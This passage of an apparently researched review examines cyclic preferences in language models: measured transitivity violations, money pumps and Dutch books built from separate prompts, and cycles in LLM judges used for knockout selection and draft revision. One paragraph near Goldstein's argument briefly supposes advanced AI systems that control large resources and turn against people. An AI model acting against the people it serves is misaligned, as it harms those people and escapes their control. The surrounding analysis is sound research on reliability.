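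The researchers tested their suggestion that a language model switches between several rankings by fitting a statistical model with up to five rankings. In most cases, it predicted answers to new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for the pedestrians and the half-lives. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to have several rankings of cities. Denver, the 19th largest city in the US, came third in two of these rankings, which together accounted for 41% of the answers, and 41st in the most common one. Triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triple.

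Switching between rankings does not explain every violation. OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess shortfall reported for the half-lives task, even though the fitted model included only one ranking for it. Gemma 4 31B also had a single ranking of the pedestrians, but its excess was about three percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings.

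The labels may also have contributed. The models saw random letters instead of "A" and "B", but in the procedure the researchers describe, each pair of items keeps the same two letters throughout. If a model favours some letters, that bias would shift its answers for some pairs and not others, which alone could violate strong stochastic transitivity. The researchers did not repeat the test with fixed labels.

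### Whether the studies disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single ranking describes large models well, but a single ranking failed in every model tested on jokes, cities, isotopes and pedestrians. Both results can hold because the studies used different tests. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, and a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having any cycles.

They also made different assumptions about random errors. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function that gives each event an average score and its own amount of variation. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The model then picks A over B almost always, B over C about 60% of the time, and A over C about 69% of the time.

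This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the model to almost always pick A over C. But the model still has a single ranking and no cyclic preferences, because in every pair it picks the option with the higher average more than half the time. The results in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* therefore rule out a single ranking only if the errors are of the same kind for every option.

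Together, the studies suggest that cycles are uncommon in capable models, at least when the options are clearly different, and that the remaining inconsistencies are not purely random. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer may therefore not remove the cycles. Enough repetition would reveal a consistent ranking if the errors were independent and equally likely for every option. But if the model switches between rankings, the majority answers may still form a cycle, however many times each question is asked.

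### Asking a model about its own cycles

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would choose to remove cycles from their preferences. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between cards in Dominion, a deck-building card game. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, they asked about every pair and listed all the cycles in the answers. They then described a cycle to the model and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove the cycle.

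GPT-4 had fewer cycles in its choices than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked whether to remove a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did not. The researchers worded the question six ways, half of which asked about keeping the cycle instead, to check that the phrasing did not decide the answer.

The number of cycles in this experiment is hard to interpret because Lucassen and colleagues counted cycles of every length. If a model ranks six cards in order but reverses its answer for the best and the worst, that one answer creates 15 cycles, only four of which have three members. The researchers considered instead counting the fewest answers a model would have to change to remove every cycle, but they could not compute it.

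The more important limitation is that the researchers recorded only the models' stated wishes and did not test whether GPT-4 made more consistent choices afterwards. A model trained on text about rational choice may well have learned that people regard cycles as a mistake, and it could give the approved answer without any change in how it picks cards. Still, the result suggests that a model might correct a cycle if someone pointed it out in the prompt. A one-shot chooser that is shown only one pair at a time has no opportunity to do this.

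### Reasoning and roles

Most of these experiments required an immediate answer, so they don't show whether models would cycle less if they reasoned first. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that tested language models on the axioms of expected utility theory. Tak and colleagues found widespread violations, but models that used more reasoning tokens (text produced while working towards an answer) complied substantially better. Transitivity was only one of the four axioms tested, so we can't infer from the overall improvement how much less often the models' choices cycled.

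Reasoning does not seem to remove the problem completely. DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 3 7B Think reasoned before choosing between jokes, cities, isotopes and pedestrians, and all three violated strong stochastic transitivity on every task. However, the researchers did not compare the same models with and without reasoning, so reasoning may still have reduced the violations.

The role a prompt assigns can also affect how consistent a model's choices are. Andrews describes two studies in which models divided a budget among goods at different prices. A model's choices are inconsistent if they imply that it prefers one bundle to a second, and the second to the first. In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent, and more so than people in similar experiments. But they used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which left few opportunities for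 inconsistency. In 2025, Wen found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. A developer who adds a role to a prompt therefore can't rely on consistency tests run without one.

### What a cycle shows about one output

A measured cycle consists of answers to several different questions, but a user usually sees only one of them. If the model switches between rankings, that answer may be consistent with a ranking that has no cycle. It can still be wrong. If three answers about a matter of fact, such as the sizes of cities, form a cycle, at least one of them is false, so someone who asks one of the three questions at random will get a false answer at least a third of the time.

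*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that when a model sees all the options together and answers with a single token, its preferences within that menu cannot form a cycle, because they follow its scores for the options. Cycles appear only when researchers compare answers from separate prompts.

Gustafsson's single-choice argument assumes that the chooser keeps its pairwise preferences when all three options are available. The experiment with the third portfolio gives some reason to doubt that language models do this, since adding even a clearly inferior option changed how they compared the other two.

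A particular list of options can contain cycles even when the overall rate of cycles is low. If 1% of triples formed a cycle, a list of 50 options would contain about 196 cyclic triples. Most would not affect the choice of the best option if one option beat all the others. But the top options are often close in quality, and a model's preferences are least stable between options that are close.

The rate of cycles also does not measure whether a one-shot chooser would return A− when A is available. The portfolio experiment is more relevant, and in it all twelve models favoured a portfolio that was better in both respects. But a model counted as favouring the better portfolio if it gave that portfolio more than half the probability, so it could still return the worse one 40% of the time.

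## Many separate queries to the same system

Suppose a warehouse stocks one of three spare parts, A, B or C. Suppliers email offers to swap one part for another, and the firm's software sends each offer to a language model in a new prompt. Each prompt lists the part in stock, the part on offer and a $10 handling fee. The model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by enough to outweigh the fee. On Monday it agrees to swap A for C, on Wednesday C for B, and on Friday B for A. The warehouse ends the week with part A again and has paid $30 in fees.

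The model carried nothing over from one prompt to the next, but the stock database recorded the holding and the fees came out of the firm's account. With a memory, the model could have followed a rule of refusing anything worse than what it had already passed up. It would then have turned down B on Wednesday, because the warehouse had given up A on Monday. It could not follow that rule because the prompt did not mention Monday's swap. Having no memory therefore removes a defence from a system that answers repeatedly about the same stock, though it is harmless in one that answers only once.

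Cyclic preferences can be exploited across separate queries only if the queries affect the same holding or account. If three strangers each ask the model which of two parts to buy, the three answers may form a cycle, but nobody pays to get back what they already had.

A price list can also link separate queries. Suppose a parts dealer asks the model, once for each pair, how much to pay to swap the worse part for the better one. The dealer then posts these offers based on the answers: B plus $5 for A, C plus $5 for B, and A plus $5 for C. Even months later, a customer who brings in A can trade it for B, then C, then A again, and leave with the original part and $15.

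Nobody has to plan the series of offers either. Suppose the warehouse receives offers at random, each equally likely to be for either of the two parts it lacks. The model accepts only one of those two parts, so it makes a swap every second offer on average. Three swaps bring back the starting part, which therefore happens every six offers on average. If the model instead ranked the parts from best to worst, it would stop swapping once the warehouse had the top-ranked part.

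This loss is not exploitation in the sense defined earlier, because the model did not know the series of offers in advance. The firm could give it that knowledge by including the supplier's whole schedule in every prompt. A model with foresight would then stop the standard pump after one swap. But it could still lose to the Upfront Money Pump, or to a trader who repeats refused offers, because backward induction requires no memory, only knowledge of the current holding and the offers to come.

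### Deciding one issue at a time

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that money pumps, like Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss), work only on an agent that decides the issues it faces one by one. He calls such an agent disunified. He assumes that the agent is competent at logic and arithmetic and prefers to be better off, and he supports the claim with examples rather than a general proof.

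A unified agent would make a single decision about the whole series. If a trader makes three offers, for example, the agent can accept or refuse them in eight ways. Refusing all three leaves it with the same part as accepting all three, without the fees, so it would not accept them all.

This protection depends on the agent's choice rule. Rabinowicz assumes that choosing A minus the fees is never acceptable when A is available. The top-cycle rule allows that choice, so a system using it might pay the fees even if it considered all the offers together.

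Isaac Levi objected to such arguments, saying that an agent in a money pump never turns down a better option that is open to it. When it gets the first offer, it can't decide how it will respond to the later ones, so it can't choose to refuse the whole series. Its preferences cost it money, as a tax would, but Levi did not think this made them irrational. Rabinowicz replied by changing the case so that the agent could decide on the whole series at the start but does not.

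Levi then argued that ignoring an available option is irrational whatever the agent prefers. Rabinowicz considers this too demanding, since people nearly always leave some options unconsidered. He suggests a weaker requirement: if an agent considers an option and another is certain to be better, it should also consider at least one such better option. An agent that decides one offer at a time meets this requirement, because it never considers accepting the whole series.

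Levi's point fits a model that answers separate prompts, because when it answers on Monday, it has no control over the answer on Friday. But the firm could avoid the loss by collecting the week's offers and having the model decide on them together, even if no single answer was at fault.

Rabinowicz concludes that such arguments support only conditional advice. Someone who wants to make decisions separately should not have cyclic preferences, because separate decisions are safer with an orderly ranking. Making decisions together also has drawbacks, since it takes more thought and, when the offers come at different times, enough self-control to carry out a plan.

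He thinks this advice matters less for offers made at the same moment, because a person would have to ignore the other offers on purpose. Software, however, can easily handle each offer without regard to the others. A firm can run a thousand copies of a model at once, each with its own prompt and no information about the other copies. If their answers all affect the same account, the firm can lose money as it would from a series of offers.

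### An argument that language models must have cycles

The warehouse example assumed that the model's preferences were cyclic. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that such preferences are unavoidable because of how language models produce text. Given a prompt, a model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. It then outputs either the most probable word (greedy selection) or a word drawn at random according to those probabilities.

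Goldstein imagines a model that is uncertain how to rank three actions. It gives some weight to each of four rankings, and its answer to each question reflects the total weight on each side.

| Ranking, best first | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |

The rankings that put A above B have a total weight of 0.4 + 0.2, so the model gives the answer "A" a probability of 60%. The same addition gives 60% for B over C and for C over A. With greedy selection, the model always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If three separate prompts ask whether it would pay a small amount for the preferred option in each pair, it outputs "yes" to all three.

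This is the same pattern as in majority voting, with the rankings as voters. The cycle appears because the model answers each question by picking the option favored by the rankings with more total weight, and ignores how the options compare overall. Suppose the system instead gave each option two points for first place in a ranking, one for second and none for last, and averaged the points by the rankings' weights. All three options would score one point, and the system would have no reason to pay for any exchange.

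Goldstein thinks the problem is structural. An agent picks the action with the highest expected value, whereas a next-word predictor picks the action description most likely to follow the prompt. Larger models would still be uncertain about the next word, so Goldstein does not expect scale to remove the cycles.

### Are the cycles guaranteed?

Goldstein describes intransitive preferences as guaranteed, and says that all a cycle requires, besides consistent probabilities, is that the model spreads its weight over enough rankings. This is not sufficient. Suppose a model gives A, B and C fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0, and its probability of picking one option over another depends on the difference in scores according to the standard formula

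p(A, B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)).

The model picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. A mixture of rankings that gives some weight to all six orders can produce these probabilities, so the model is as uncertain as the argument requires. Under greedy selection, the model always picks the option with the higher score, so its choices still don't form a cycle. Goldstein mentions such models in a footnote but leaves them for later work.

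A cycle also requires that no ranking has more than half the weight, because that ranking would decide every pair. As with majority votes, there is also no cycle if one of the three options is never ranked last.

The argument also assumes what Goldstein calls semantic coherence, meaning that a model's probabilities for answers to different questions reflect a single underlying view. For example, its probability of answering yes to "Is A true?" should equal its probability of answering no to "Is A not true?" Models sometimes fail such tests. Goldstein cites the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". This failure was less common in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

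A model could avoid the cycle by giving up this coherence. It could first choose between A and B and between B and C, then derive its choice between A and C from those answers. Goldstein replies that this would tend to make the model worse at predicting text, which its training rewards, but he concedes that it has not been proved impossible.

The same reply applies less well to later training on human comparisons, which can make a model much more certain of one answer. Goldstein treats this training as irrelevant because the model still outputs words according to their probabilities, but the argument also depends on the model being uncertain.

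Song and colleagues, among others, measured low rates of cycles. These results are evidence against treating cycles as the normal result of predicting words, but they do not refute the claim that cycles might occur with some set of options. Goldstein's table is best read as showing that a next-word predictor can have a cycle even when none of the rankings it draws on has one.

Goldstein accepts that the argument applies mainly to separate prompts. A model that can see its earlier answers in its context can make the next one fit them. For example, after picking A over B and B over C, it can pick A over C, much as a resolute chooser would. Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be consistent across all prompts, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one conversation. The argument is a problem for the agent of the model but not necessarily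 for the agent of the context.

Goldstein also suggests that if advanced AI systems controlled large resources and turned against people, people might use the cycles to take those resources away through repeated trades, even if the systems knew what was happening. But this would require the systems to keep answering offers in separate prompts. A system capable of running a business could presumably read its own trading records, which would put its earlier choices into the context.

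### Repeating an offer until the system accepts

Goldstein claims that a model that draws its words at random can produce a cycle as soon as it gives weight to two different rankings, but this is not true of every pair of rankings. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, both put C last, so no combination of answers about the three options can form a cycle. The model will still sometimes swap A for B and sometimes B for A, and a trader could charge for both swaps.

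A trader can exploit this by repeating refused offers. Someone who has just refused an offer may remember why, but a model with no record of the refusal treats the repeated offer as new. A simple calculation of the effect assumes that each answer is independent of the others, that the fee does not change the chance of acceptance, that the trader can repeat an offer at no cost, and that accepted swaps are final.

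Suppose the model accepts each swap in Goldstein's cycle 60% of the time. The trader then needs an average of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, offers to complete one swap. A lap of three swaps takes five offers on average, compared with three under greedy selection.

Now suppose a different model ranks A above B and B above C, but makes mistakes. It accepts 90% of upgrades and 10% of downgrades. If the model starts with A, a trader needs ten offers on average to get it to accept C. Swapping C for B and then B for A takes about 1.1 offers each. The full cycle takes about 12 offers, after which the model's principal has A again and has paid three fees.

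A trader can therefore lead a system through a lap of trades even if its preferences are not cyclic, so a loss to repeated offers is not evidence of cyclic preferences. A firm can tell the two cases apart by asking the system about each offer several times and taking the majority answer. Under the same assumptions, the average number of offers the trader needs for a lap changes as follows.

| Model | One answer per offer | Majority of 3 answers | Majority of 11 answers |
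|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, accepts each swap 60% of the time | 5 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Orderly, accepts 90% of upgrades and 10% of downgrades | 12 | 38 | About 3,400 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated queries removes most of the orderly model's mistakes, so the trader has to wait much longer for it to accept a downgrade. But the answers the cyclic model gives 60% of the time express its actual preferences, and a majority vote makes it follow them more reliably. A firm that adds repeated queries to make its system safer could therefore make a cyclic system easier to pump.

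The assumption of independent answers is important here. A model that gives the same answer every time will keep refusing an offer it has refused once, and taking a majority of its answers will not correct its mistakes. A trader might then reword the offer or reorder the options, since either can change a model's choice.

The firm can limit the damage without giving the model a memory. The database that records the warehouse's stock could also record refused offers and block repeats, even reworded ones, so that each swap gets only one attempt. The cyclic model would then make all three swaps 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the orderly one 8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1).

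### Measuring how much a trader could extract

The number of offers is a poor measure of how much money is at stake. In 2011, Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index, which estimates the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting inconsistencies in the shopper's purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with two shopping trips.

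On the first trip, the shopper spends $11 on basket 1, although basket 2 would have cost $8. On the second, prices have changed, and the shopper spends $9 on basket 2, although basket 1 would have cost $7. The first purchase suggests a preference for basket 1 and the second a preference for basket 2. The shopper spent $3 more than the other basket cost on the first trip and $2 more on the second. The index divides these surpluses by the total spending:

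(3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 0.25.

The shopper paid $20 for the two baskets but could have had both for $15 by buying each on the other trip. For longer cycles, the calculation compares the cost of each basket with that of the next one in the cycle, using prices from the trip on which the shopper bought the first of the two.

A record of purchases usually contains several overlapping cycles. Kader adds a third trip to the example, which creates two more cycles with indices of 0.125 and 0.2. The mean of the three is about 0.19. With 25 purchases there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so researchers often consider only short ones. Kader instead estimates the mean from random samples of cycles. For 396 households with inconsistent purchases, the results were close to those from using only cycles of four purchases or fewer.

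A developer could calculate the same index for a model by giving it a budget and a set of prices in each of many separate prompts. Andrews notes that the index is above zero exactly when the choices are inconsistent, but that it can jump when a choice changes only slightly. The index measures what a trader could extract in principle, while an actual loss would require a trader who could deal with the system at the right prices and collect the surplus.

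Researchers have also built money pumps directly from language models' answers. *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Andrews, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) shows that language models' intransitive rankings can be exploited by money pumps and their inconsistent probabilities by Dutch books, and it proposes ways to repair these weaknesses. Such a money pump shows that a losing series of trades exists. Whether a firm that uses the model could lose money this way depends on whether its queries share a holding or an account.

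Dutch books arise from separate queries much as in the example of the dealer's price list. Goldstein describes a model that gives event A a probability of 30%, event B 40%, and "A or B" 30%, although A and B cannot both happen. Suppose it trades bets that pay $100 at prices that match these probabilities. It buys the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30. Any $100 it wins on A or B goes to the buyer of the third bet, so it loses $40 whatever happens.

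In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how large such losses could be for 15 models. They showed each model a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. Each question went to an independent session, as if from a different user.

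In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be slightly negative and 0.3833 that it would be slightly positive. For a range that covered exactly these two, it gave 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. A trader could buy bets on the two smaller ranges, sell a bet on the larger one, and be certain of a profit.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that raising the stakes can make the profit from a Dutch book arbitrarily large. Andrews and Sarkar therefore reported the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, where a bet's stake is the amount it pays if it wins. This averaged about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent of the 15 models, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent.

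These figures concern probabilities, not preferences among options, so they do not show how often the models' choices cycle or how much a money pump could extract from them. Nobody made the profits, because nobody could trade on the models' forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar use the sums only to measure inconsistency.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt instead of asking them separately, the inconsistency almost disappeared. This fits Rabinowicz's view that a competent agent is vulnerable only when it decides issues one by one. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced the inconsistency, but pairing events with looser logical connections increased it.

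Asking the same question again helped much less. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five rounds 95% of the time, so averaging its answers removed little of the inconsistency. If its answers to trade offers were equally stable, a trader would gain little by repeating an offer word for word. Irrelevant details had a larger effect. Inconsistency increased when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning, and increased more when the user offered a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A firm that wants consistent answers can put related questions in one prompt, but not when the questions come from different customers at different times.

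## Knockout selection and iterative refinement inside the system

A system may make many choices before it returns one answer. Developers often have a language model write several drafts and then have a judge, which can be the same model or a second one, pick the best. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang et al., 2025) describes judges that filter responses this way while a system is running, and others that supply feedback for training new models. Judges commonly compare two drafts at a time, so a single query can contain the series of choices that a money pump requires.

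### A money pump inside one query

Suppose a company's support system writes four replies to a customer. Three are replies A, B and C from the table of accuracy, brevity and tone. The fourth, A−, is a copy of A with a small factual error and a less friendly last line. The judge prefers whichever reply does better on at least two of the three criteria, so it prefers A to A−. It also prefers A− to B, because A− is still more accurate and friendlier than B.

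The system uses knockout selection. It compares two replies, keeps the winner, and compares that with the next reply on the list:

1. A meets C, and C wins.
2. C meets B, and B wins.
3. B meets A−, and A− wins.

The system returns A− although A was on the menu, because the judge never compared the two.

These trades are the same as those in the standard money pump, and all five of its conditions hold. The current winner is the holding, the list sets the order of the offers, and the fee is the drop in quality from A to A−. The judge's preferences stay the same throughout. Separability holds because the judge is given only the two replies it is comparing and has no record of those it has eliminated.

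The argument that nobody can exploit a one-shot chooser depends on the chooser not picking A− from a menu that also contains A. A knockout can pick A− from such a menu, even though the user sends one query and gets one output. Exploitation also requires advance knowledge of the whole decision problem. The judge lacks that knowledge, but the system as a whole has it if it writes all four replies before the first comparison. Either way, the customer gets a worse reply than the system could have sent without giving anything up.

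When there are no ties, a knockout always returns a member of the top cycle, the smallest group of options that nothing outside it beats. The final winner beat the reply it replaced, which had beaten the one before, so a chain of wins leads from the winner to every other entrant. On this menu all four replies are in the top cycle, and each of them wins in some order:

| Reply | Orders in which it wins, out of 24 |
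|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| A− | 2 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 10 |

A knockout bracket with two opening comparisons and a final would never return A− from this menu, because the winner needs two wins and A− beats only B. This no longer holds for longer lists, where A− could meet several replies that resemble B.

### The order of comparison decides the winner

If the menu contains only A, B and C, the last entrant always wins. When A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. When A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B. When B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any of the three win by putting it last.

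Committees that vote on proposals two at a time have the same problem. In voting theory, "agenda" can mean the order of these votes and how later votes depend on earlier ones. Schwartz explains in *Cycles and Social Choice* that when majority preferences form a cycle and voters act strategically, the outcome depends on the agenda even if the proposals stay the same.

Strategic voters look ahead, so the last entrant no longer wins. Suppose A meets B, and the winner meets C. The voters can see that A would lose to C and B would beat C. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, and a majority prefers B. In each of the three possible agendas, strategic voting selects the proposal that beats the last entrant. The agenda setter can still get any result, but needs a different order.

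A judge that used the same kind of foresight would never return A− from the four-reply menu, whatever the order. In the order that produced A− above, it would end with C. But looking ahead requires verdicts on pairs that a knockout normally skips, including the pair A and A−, so the system would lose most of the reduction in comparisons that makes a knockout attractive.

Schwartz adds that cycles make the outcome depend on how a legislature combines or divides its questions. Similarly, a system that picks an opening paragraph and then a closing paragraph could produce a different reply from a system that compares whole drafts.

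Someone can change the winner of a knockout without controlling the whole order. Suppose a purchasing system compares bids as they arrive and each time keeps the one its judge prefers. If bid A arrives first and bid B second, B loses. The supplier of B can win by arranging for bid C to arrive between them, because C eliminates A and B then eliminates C. The supplier doesn't need access to the judge, and C never has a chance of winning.

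The same thing can happen even if no supplier plans it. The order might come from file names, arrival times or how long each draft took to write. A developer who thinks of the drafts as an unordered set may not realise that the order affects the result.

### Revising a draft until it gets worse

In iterative refinement, a system revises a draft repeatedly and keeps each revision that the judge prefers to the current version. A language model writes each candidate in response to the last, so the set of candidates is not fixed in advance.

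Suppose the support system starts with reply A, which is accurate but long. The first revision, C, is shorter and friendlier than A but less accurate. The second, B, is more accurate and shorter than C but less friendly. The third, A−, is more accurate and friendlier than B but longer. The judge accepts each revision because it does better than the previous draft on two of the three criteria. The company has paid for three rounds of revision and ends with a slightly worse version of A.

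A log of this process would record three improvements in three rounds. Each entry would be correct as a comparison of two drafts, so a developer who tracks how often the judge accepts revisions would not see a problem.

Several common stopping rules don't help:

- A rule that stops when the judge rejects a revision never takes effect if each new revision is the next one in the cycle.
- A rule that stops when a draft repeats misses A−, because its text differs from A.
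- A fixed number of rounds does end the process, but the number determines the output. The system returns C after one round, B after two and A− after three.

Fixing the number of rounds also makes it hard to tell whether more revision helps. The judge prefers the output after two rounds to the output after one, but it prefers the original draft to the output after two. A developer would therefore conclude that revision improves the reply if they compared two rounds with one, but that it makes the reply worse if they compared two rounds with none.

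Each further lap might cause another loss by introducing a factual error, as long as the long reply remains more accurate than B. Once the accumulated errors make it less accurate than B, the judge rejects the revision and the losses stop.

A refinement loop cycles only if the reviser proposes drafts in this order. The reviser might instead keep every earlier improvement, or change so little that the judge rejects the revision. The available measurements cover judges, not whole refinement loops, so they show how often a judge's verdicts would allow a cycle. Actual cycles are probably less frequent.

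### How often judges' verdicts cycle

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested four language models as judges on 30 documents, each with eight summaries. The judges compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge. Because eight summaries make 56 triples, even these low rates left between 33% and 50% of documents with at least one cycle on coherence. On fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached 67% for one judge.

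The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. Two of the judges had no coherence cycles on at least half of the documents. On the worst document for Mistral Small 3.1, however, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Random verdicts would produce 14 on average, and eight summaries can produce at most 20.

A developer can count such cycles without checking each triple. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that needs only the number of comparisons each option wins. If there are n options and option i wins sᵢ comparisons,

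number of cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

In the four-reply menu, A and C each win two comparisons, and A− and B each win one. The formula gives 4 − 2 = 2 cycles, one among A, B and C and the other among A−, B and C.

Pokharel and colleagues had three small models compare households that needed housing and patients who needed emergency care. In a standard model of noisy judgement with evenly spaced options, the share of triples that form cycles falls as the list grows, because most pairs are then far apart. In the study's data, that share stayed about the same, so a list ten times as long would contain roughly a thousand times as many cycles.

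They also found that consistent verdicts within a run do not guarantee a stable ranking from one run to another. Of the three models, Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen 2.5 7B produced the most similar rankings across runs. Running a knockout twice is therefore a poor test for cycles, since a judge with stable but cyclic verdicts will return A− every time if the order stays the same.

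#### A study that found no cycles

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 3 12B, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. The models judged which text was easier to understand or which essay was better. For every model on both sets, 0.0% of triples formed a strict cycle, rounded to one decimal place.

The difference from Gupta and Kumar's results may come partly from how the two studies handled the order of the options. Brocai and Becker asked about each pair in both orders and treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Gupta and Kumar asked about each pair three times, so they could not have used both orders equally often. Some of their cycles may reflect a preference for a position in the prompt. The two studies also used different judges and texts.

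Despite the zero rate, a knockout with these judges may still be unsafe, because many knockouts compare each pair only once and the order of the drafts can then decide the winner. When Brocai and Becker reversed the order of the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini changed its verdict in 20% of pairs, and in 97% of those pairs it favoured the first text. On the essays it changed its verdict in 27% of pairs, and in those pairs it almost always favoured the second text. If a system always put the current winner first, this judge would tend to keep the winner on the school texts and eliminate it on the essays.

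Ties can also cause a loss if the system lets a new draft replace one that the judge rates as equal. In 4% to 29% of triples, the judge rated A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but not A and C. The system could then move from A to B to C and end with a draft that the judge rates below A. It can avoid this by keeping the current draft when there is a tie.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, likewise traced most violations of transitivity to ties. They tested judges on sets of five answers and found at least one violation in 15% of sets for Llama 3.1 70B and 24% for GPT-4o. These figures are higher than the rates for triples partly because each set contains ten triples and the count includes contradictory ties.

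#### Drafts of similar quality

Brocai and Becker argue that such inconsistencies often do little damage to a ranking. Judges are most inconsistent about texts of similar quality, and swapping two similar texts barely changes a ranking of 200. Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict in 78% of pairs of school texts, but its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers'.

This is less reassuring for a system that picks one of several drafts from a single model, because the drafts may all be similar in quality. To test this case, Feng and colleagues collected six answers to each of 650 questions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another six from models of very different ability. Judges were roughly three times as inconsistent when the answers were closer in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best judges, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. A judge could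 also fail by changing its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so this figure is not a rate of cycles.

People were inconsistent too. Feng and colleagues measured how many verdicts on a question would have to change to make the ranking consistent. For human judges on complex questions, the average was about 6.5, counting each pair of six answers in both orders. Replacing the automatic judge with a person might therefore not remove the problem.

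Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar effect with older judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers that groups of three language models gave to the same instructions. Its verdicts violated transitivity on about 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in ability, and on 8% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every group.

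When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no three models formed a cycle. Many evaluations rank models by how often they beat one fixed baseline model, though, and the ranking still depended on which baseline was used. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same rank throughout. A system that picks a reply to one customer has no other instructions to average over, so cycles in individual verdicts affect it directly.

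#### Reasoning before a verdict

Letting a judge write out its reasoning does not reliably reduce cycles. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on sets of five summaries. Between 83% and 96% of the sets were free of cycles when the models answered directly, compared with 43% to 82% when they reasoned first. The paper suggests that reasoning may lead a judge to apply different standards to different pairs.

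*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that judges gave more intransitive verdicts when they wrote out their reasoning, although they became more accurate. These results come from older models, and Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning made newer ones slightly more consistent. Asking the judge to write its own scoring criteria first helped more, with an 11% reduction in the number of verdicts that would have to change for the judge to be consistent. That fits the explanation that judges otherwise change their standards from pair to pair.

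### Remedies and what they cost

A knockout among ten drafts needs nine comparisons. The remedies below either use more comparisons or discard some of the information comparisons provide.

| Method | Judgements for ten drafts | Can it return A− when A is available? | Can the order decide the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Knockout in random order | 9 | Yes, but nobody can arrange it | Yes, but only by chance |
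| Comparing all pairs | 45 | No, with a suitable choice rule | Only if it breaks ties |
| Beating every draft accepted so far | 9 to 45 | No | Yes |
| Scoring each draft | 10 | No, if A scores higher | Only if it breaks ties |

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgements in pairwise methods. Xu and colleagues found that using both orders reduced non-transitive verdicts by 17% to 44% compared with a random order, but only for the stronger judge.

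#### Comparing all pairs

With all the verdicts, the system can apply the uncovered rule, which excludes A−. Counting wins also excludes A−, because A beats A− and everything A− beats. The system still has to choose among the remaining drafts, and it could use a maximal lottery if it needs to prevent steering.

Another approach is to reverse as few verdicts as possible until no cycle remains. On the four-reply menu, reversing the verdict for B over C removes both cycles and gives the order C, A, A−, B. But the new ranking is not necessarily closer to the truth. When Gupta and Kumar tried this approach on their coherence rankings, it agreed with human ratings better than simple win counts did for one judge, worse for another and equally well for two.

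Xu and colleagues ranked models by comparing all pairs, and the ranking was closer to human preferences than one based on a fixed baseline. The correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% after they corrected for a bias towards long answers. They also proposed a method that needs fewer matches because it compares each new model only with others of similar strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes five matches instead of 19, each over the full set of instructions.

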